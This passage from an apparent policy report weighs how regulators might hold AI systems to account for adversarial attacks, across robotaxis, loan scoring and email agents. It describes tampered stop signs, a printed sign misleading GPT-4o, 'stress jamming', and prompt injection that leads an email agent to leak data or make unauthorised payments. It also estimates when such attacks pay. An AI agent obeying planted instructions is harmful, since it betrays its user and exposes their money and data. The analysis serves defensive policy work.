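For cyber incidents, the proposed guidance refers manufacturers to Regulation 155 where it applies. An earlier draft would have required them to report when someone had compromised a safety-relevant control unit. A later proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, widens this to any cybersecurity threat to such a unit. This would still cover only threats to control units, so the same argument about stickers could arise again. A crash caused by a sticker should be reportable in any case as a safety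 event.

The regulation may give attackers an opportunity by requiring automated cars to have ways to detect and respond to instructions from "road safety agents", such as police officers. According to the draft guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, these instructions may come through lights, sirens, spoken messages or written signs. A car that obeys a police officer's written sign needs some way to recognise a fake one, the problem that the Arizona man's T-shirt created for Waymo. Manufacturers may instead have a remote operator deal with the officer, and the operator might notice that a sign is fake.

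The drafters expect to revise the rules. A new working group will first meet in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. Japan has asked for a review of "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does everything from reading the camera images to choosing the car's actions. According to the summaries in GlobalAutoRegs, these systems depend less on detailed maps, and investigators may struggle to find out why they went wrong. This could make manipulation harder to detect, because a map is one of the few things that can reveal a hidden stop sign, and a crash caused by tape is easy to mistake for an ordinary one if nobody can trace the car's decision.

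The Netherlands has suggested regulating AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's management processes instead of technical requirements, which would avoid the need for product-specific AI tests. This approach would make a numerical limit on successful attacks less likely.

### The United States and China

The United States and China don't apply UN regulations of this kind. They belong to a parallel agreement, under which the UN forum approved a companion text, Global Technical Regulation 26. Its requirements are much the same, but they aren't binding in a country until that country writes them into its own law.

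In January 2026, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, asked for public comments on the draft in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Its questions included whether the text conflicted with American standards and how it might affect innovation. A country that can't adopt the text is expected to explain why in writing. As of May, no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force.

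NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters, including one on safety cases and one on roadworks, but none specifically on cybersecurity or deliberate interference. The agency could still cover those last two topics in a chapter with a broader title.

China supported the UN rules but wants to go further. In January, its representative told the working party that China's national regulation builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions.

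### Do any of these rules set a number?

Article 15 and Regulation 155 set no maximum attack success rate, and the automated-driving regulation largely avoids pass/fail criteria. None of the three appears to require a lower average error rate to account for possible attacks. The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, and the UN benchmark is a good human driver, with no extra margin for the machine's vulnerability to attack. Where the rules address manipulation, they treat resistance to it as a separate duty, described in words such as "appropriate" and "proportionate".

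An approval authority could set a numerical limit under Regulation 155 without the public knowing, for instance that no more than one in 20 spoofing attempts may succeed in its tests. Before it first grants approvals, it has to tell the other authorities through a secure database what minimum performance levels it has adopted and how it checks them. The others have 14 days to comment. A manufacturer could in principle seek approval from an authority with an easier test, although the authorities are supposed to discuss their differences and agree on a common interpretation.

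For ordinary driving, the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles suggest an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation, though manufacturers may use other measures. For a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, that comes to between three and four deaths a year. The target does not distinguish between accidents and attacks, so a single night of tampering that killed four people would use up the whole year's allowance. An authority could not tell from the figure beforehand whether the fleet was open to such an attack. It would have to specify an attacker and run the test.

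## Does exploitability justify a lower permitted error rate or a different requirement?

A regulator could lower the permitted average error rate and let the margin cover attacks too, which is simpler than describing an attacker and running tests. Engineers similarly build bridges to carry more than the heaviest load they expect. No test can include every attack, so a margin might compensate for the ones that testers miss. If a self-driving car may make only a tenth as many ordinary errors as a human driver, attackers can add many errors before the car becomes more dangerous than the driver. Regulators can also check an average by counting errors, without guessing how someone might alter a road sign.

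### How much protection a margin gives

The risk formula shows how big the margin has to be. Take the invented person who makes 50 errors per million decisions, whether or not anyone attacks. A machine does at least as well if its ordinary error rate e satisfies

e ≤ (e_h − qs) / (1 − q),

where e_h is the person's error rate, q the share of decisions that someone attacks and s the attack success rate.

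| Share of decisions attacked | Highest e per million, if attacks work half the time | Highest e per million, if attacks work 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 49.5 | 49.99 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 45 | 49.9 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 25 | 49.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 49 |
| 1 in 1,000 | No rate is low enough | 40 |

Suppose half of all attacks succeed. If attackers target one decision in a million, a margin of 1% is enough. If they target one in 20,000, the machine's ordinary error rate must be half the person's, and at one in 10,000 it must make no ordinary errors. If attacks are more frequent than that, no margin is enough. When errors under attack do more harm than ordinary ones, margins stop being enough at a lower attack rate. A margin also doesn't discourage attackers, because it leaves their success rate unchanged.

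A lower permitted error rate would protect more if reducing ordinary errors also made machines harder to attack. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, say people should assume that a model that makes more ordinary errors is less secure. The simplest attacker they describe feeds the machine unaltered inputs until it gets one wrong. Suppose a machine misreads one picture in 100,000, and the attacker has a copy that reads 30 pictures a second and some way to spot the wrong answers. The search would take about an hour. If the machine were ten times as reliable, it would take about nine hours, which would still not be a serious obstacle. Gilmer and colleagues also cite a result for an artificial data set, in which an attacker could reliably find errors even when the model got fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs wrong.

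Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagrees with his colleagues in a separate passage. He thinks the number of errors matters less for security than whether they are easy to find, easy to repeat and common to many models. Later evidence mostly supports him. KataGo's users noticed very few weaknesses, but an attacker needed only one to beat it. GPT-4o made fewer mistakes than a smaller model until somebody put up a printed sign, and then it made more. Requiring a lower average error rate could even do harm if manufacturers achieved it by relying on faint clues that an attacker can reverse.

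Requiring robustness has drawbacks too. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model that every attack fools with a robust one that attacks don't affect, and assume that all errors are equally harmful. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attackers alter 1% of inputs, the robust one is worth having only if it is at least 94.05% accurate. Training it may also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. Requiring robustness in every product would therefore waste money and cause extra errors wherever attacks are rare.

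### Is it the attacker's fault?

Some people would reject any special standard, because the person who tapes the sign is responsible for the crash. Tampering with road signs is already a crime, and nobody expects a windscreen to survive a brick dropped from a bridge. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, an article in the Texas Law Review, describes a hypothetical case in which a driver swerves towards a self-driving car for fun, to see what it will do, and the car avoids him by hitting a third car. Most people would blame the driver who swerved. But the people in the third car are hurt whoever is to blame, and that driver may have no money or be miles away.

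American negligence law can hold both the criminal and the manufacturer responsible. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, a talk on cyberattacks, Widen (2022) explains that someone can be liable for harm caused by another person's crime if the harm was reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The usual test of reasonable care is whether a precaution costs less than the harm multiplied by its likelihood. Suppose that fixing 10,000 cars at $20 each, or $200,000 in total, would prevent an attack that would do $50 million of damage. If the chance of an attack is 1%, the expected damage is $500,000 and the manufacturer should pay for the fix. If the chance is 0.1%, the expected damage is only $50,000, less than the fix would cost. The manufacturer's duty therefore depends on the likelihood of an attack, which nobody can estimate well. Widen expects juries to decide such cases.

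Winkelman, Buenaventura and colleagues (2019), in *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles*, also conclude that manufacturers may face civil liability when criminals hack their cars. They expect courts to give great weight to whether anyone knew that attackers had already exploited the weakness. They were considering break-ins to a car's systems, but a similar argument would apply to altered signs. Researchers have published attacks of that kind since at least 2018, so a manufacturer could hardly call one unforeseeable. However, a manufacturer might fare better in court if it had never tested its own cars, which is a reason to make testing compulsory instead of relying on lawsuits.

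Lawsuits also work badly when one flaw affects a whole fleet. Winkelman and colleagues warn that a large attack could bankrupt companies and exceed what insurers can pay, leaving some victims with nothing, and they suggest that governments consider backing the insurers. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses schemes that quickly compensate people harmed by AI agents without deciding who was at fault. These schemes address the complaint that victims suffer no matter who is to blame, but someone still has to repair the flaw.

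The claim that these attacks are already crimes is also weaker for software agents than for road signs. Khanna argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that gaps in cybercrime law leave planted instructions uncovered. The attacker only publishes a sentence that an agent happens to read, without stealing a password or breaking into anything. For civil claims, Abungu (2026) proposes in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that American courts relax the foreseeability test when an autonomous agent injures someone and the test would make it hard for that person to win. Courts would use clear categories that favour the injured person to decide whether a company owed a duty of care, but would still examine the facts to decide whether the company was careless and whether its carelessness caused the injury. The proposal covers unexpected agent behaviour in general. It would help most where a company could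 say that nobody had foreseen the exact wording of an attack.

### The cost of waiting

Strict rules can lead to more deaths by keeping safer machines off the road. In the report *The Enemy of Good*, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, estimated the effect across 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them. In one, self-driving cars go on sale in the United States in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and are about 90% safer by 2035. In the other, regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. By 2070, the early cars have saved 1.1 million lives and the late ones 580,000. According to the report's abstract, waiting didn't reduce long-term deaths under any conditions that RAND explored.

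To cancel out the difference of 520,000 lives, attackers would have to kill more than 10,000 people a year for 50 years. Nothing so far suggests that attacks would kill close to that many. The estimate assumes that cars improve mainly by driving on public roads, so waiting would sacrifice fewer lives if developers could improve them in simulations. Kalra's spouse was president of a self-driving vehicle company at the time, though RAND says this had no influence on the report.

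Kalra and Groves give a strong reason not to wait 20 years for near-perfect cars, but a robustness requirement need not cause that long a delay. The tests on the car-park roof took only about two hours per car. Repairing a flaw can take much longer, as it did with the Go programs, and a regulator would have to decide whether the cars could keep driving in the meantime. Kalra thinks the right time to introduce the cars is probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect, and that a public backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, which might lead to more deaths than anything else. A coordinated attack on a fleet seems just as likely to cause such a backlash, so people who want self-driving cars soon also have a reason to test for attacks.

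### Do researchers study the wrong attackers?

Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone who wanted a car to miss a stop sign would bother with a carefully designed pattern. Knocking the sign over is easier, takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so carmakers already have to design for missing ones. Gilmer and colleagues found well over 50 defence papers that assumed an attacker who receives a random picture and may change it only slightly, but they couldn't find a real product whose attackers would need changes that nobody could notice.

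This is a good reason to test whole cars, not just their sign-reading software. A car that approaches junctions carefully enough to cope with a fallen sign should also cope with a hidden one. But unlike a fallen sign, a pattern can affect just one company's cars and go unnoticed.

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) make a related argument from the behaviour of real criminals. In August 2022, they searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures and found only two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Of 88 papers on the subject at leading security conferences, 63% tested attacks or defences on images and only 20% used real systems. Real systems can be much harder to attack than a model on its own. A spammer on Facebook has to get past checks for automated posting, fake accounts and unusual behaviour before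 software examines the content, and usually can't tell which check failed. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intruders, repeats the point that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients.

These critics mostly dispute how attackers work, though, not whether attacks succeed. Apruzzese and colleagues also analysed a competition in which contestants had to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams fooled every detector with every page. One person did it alone in 12 days with 608 trial submissions to the detectors. The winners needed only 320, but that took two people 42 days, so the number of trials alone is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025)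 also notes that an attacker who can't compute gradients could search by trial and error.

If skilled labour is the main cost, AI is making attacks cheaper. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a set of hacking challenges that they had earlier given to people. In 2025, even technically skilled people with chatbots and eight hours had almost never solved the harder ones. By April 2026, AI agents could solve every challenge in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. Nobody was defending the target computers, and breaking into a computer is a different task from designing a sticker. But organisations that used to be safe because attacking them wasn't worth anyone's time may soon become worthwhile targets. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this argument about companies that spend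 little on security.

Defenders can use the same tools. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on five pieces of software whose flaws weren't public. The models scored better at repairing the software than at attacking it on two of the five pieces, and worse on the other three. In 92 of 524 checks, another attack succeeded after a repair stopped the original one. A regulator who accepts a repair because it stops the known attack will therefore sometimes approve a machine that is still vulnerable.

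Even Raff and colleagues, who are sceptical about the threat today, expect it to grow as companies improve their ordinary security. The dispute over gradients hardly matters for planted instructions, because those attacks don't require gradients.

### A robotaxi, a loan score and an email agent

The right standard depends on who would attack a machine, how, and what people would use instead.

| | Robotaxi | Loan score | Email agent |
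|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Weak for most people, though a few want to stop the cars and someone might want a crash | Strong for nearly every applicant | Strong for thieves anywhere in the world |
| Cost of an attack | A roll of tape or a $50 infrared torch, and a trip to the junction | An evening of phone calls | Less than a cent per email |
| Harm | Injury or death, possibly at many junctions in one night | Bad loans, and honest applicants who lose out | Anything from a false summary to stolen money |
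| Detectability | Low for a designed pattern, high for a traffic cone | Low until borrowers default | Low, because the user may never see the planted text |
| Human alternative | Drivers with more than five times the injury crash rate | A loan officer, or no loan | An assistant who may click on phishing emails |
| Standard that fits best | Robustness requirement | Robustness requirement, tested with people who know the rule | Limits on use |

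Waymo's robotaxis would already pass a rule that allowed only a fifth of the human injury crash rate, without being tested on a sign altered with tape. That margin is useful, but it wouldn't help much if somebody exploited a flaw common to the whole fleet. A robustness requirement would address such attacks more directly. For instance, a regulator could require the car to stop at any altered stop sign that a careful driver would still recognise, and set a maximum success rate for an attacker who has a car of the same model, a small budget and all the published methods. The regulator would need to repeat the tests after each repair and as new methods appear.

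Taking the cars off the road during repairs would also lead to injuries, since people driving the same distance would have about 12 more injury crashes a week than the cars would. A halt therefore makes sense if attackers seem likely to cause more injuries than that, but not every time a researcher finds a new pattern.

Anderson and Shumailov think that making models immune to attack often costs too much. They would rather have a machine detect the attack and switch to a more cautious mode, in which a car, for example, might slow down and stop. They also warn of "stress jamming", in which someone fills an area with adversarial examples to keep machines in that mode. People who already obstruct driverless cars, such as the man in Denver who boxes in Waymos with cones, might use this tactic. Anderson and Shumailov also propose training each copy of a model to avoid its own secret set of internal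 responses. An altered input that provokes one of these responses sets off an alarm, and an attack developed on one copy may not work on the next. If that worked on a whole fleet, it would reduce the advantage that attackers get from identical software.

For a loan score, a lower permitted error rate could favour a rule that is easy to game, like the standard one in Nairobi. It would be better to reveal the rule to a sample of applicants, let them respond, and then measure the errors. Raff and colleagues include banks among the organisations that should take robustness seriously, because a successful attack is so lucrative. Lenders already have reasons to run such a test, since they lose the money. The case for making it compulsory is stronger when the score decides who gets public benefits, because mistakes then harm taxpayers and honest applicants. Capping the size of first loans would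 also help against the rare professional fraudster, such as the one with 30 SIM cards.

An email agent faces attackers who can try again at almost no cost and from any country. *Prompt Injection Hacking*, an alert from the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, warns that a planted instruction could make an agent with access to a company's systems send out data, make unauthorised payments or install malicious software. Afterwards, it may be hard to establish what happened. *Acting with AI* (2026) contrasts a program that drafts an email for a person to check, where the chain of causes is short and clear, with agents that act alone, where it is long and partly hidden.

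A human assistant would fall for some tricks too, but an employer can question the assistant, who has a job to lose. Kolt (2026), in the Notre Dame Law Review, doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as well on AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and on a huge scale.

A lower attack success rate alone is unlikely to deter thieves. Suppose a tailored email costs 0.4 cents to produce, a successful one earns $1,000, and failure carries no penalty. The attack is profitable if it succeeds more than once in 250,000 attempts. Attacks on Claude Fable 5.1, among the most resistant models tested, succeeded about once in 1,000 attempts. Limits on use reduce what the thief can gain. If the agent can pay only people its user has already approved, a successful email might earn the thief $1 instead of $1,000, and the attack would then have to succeed more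 than once in 250 attempts to be profitable.
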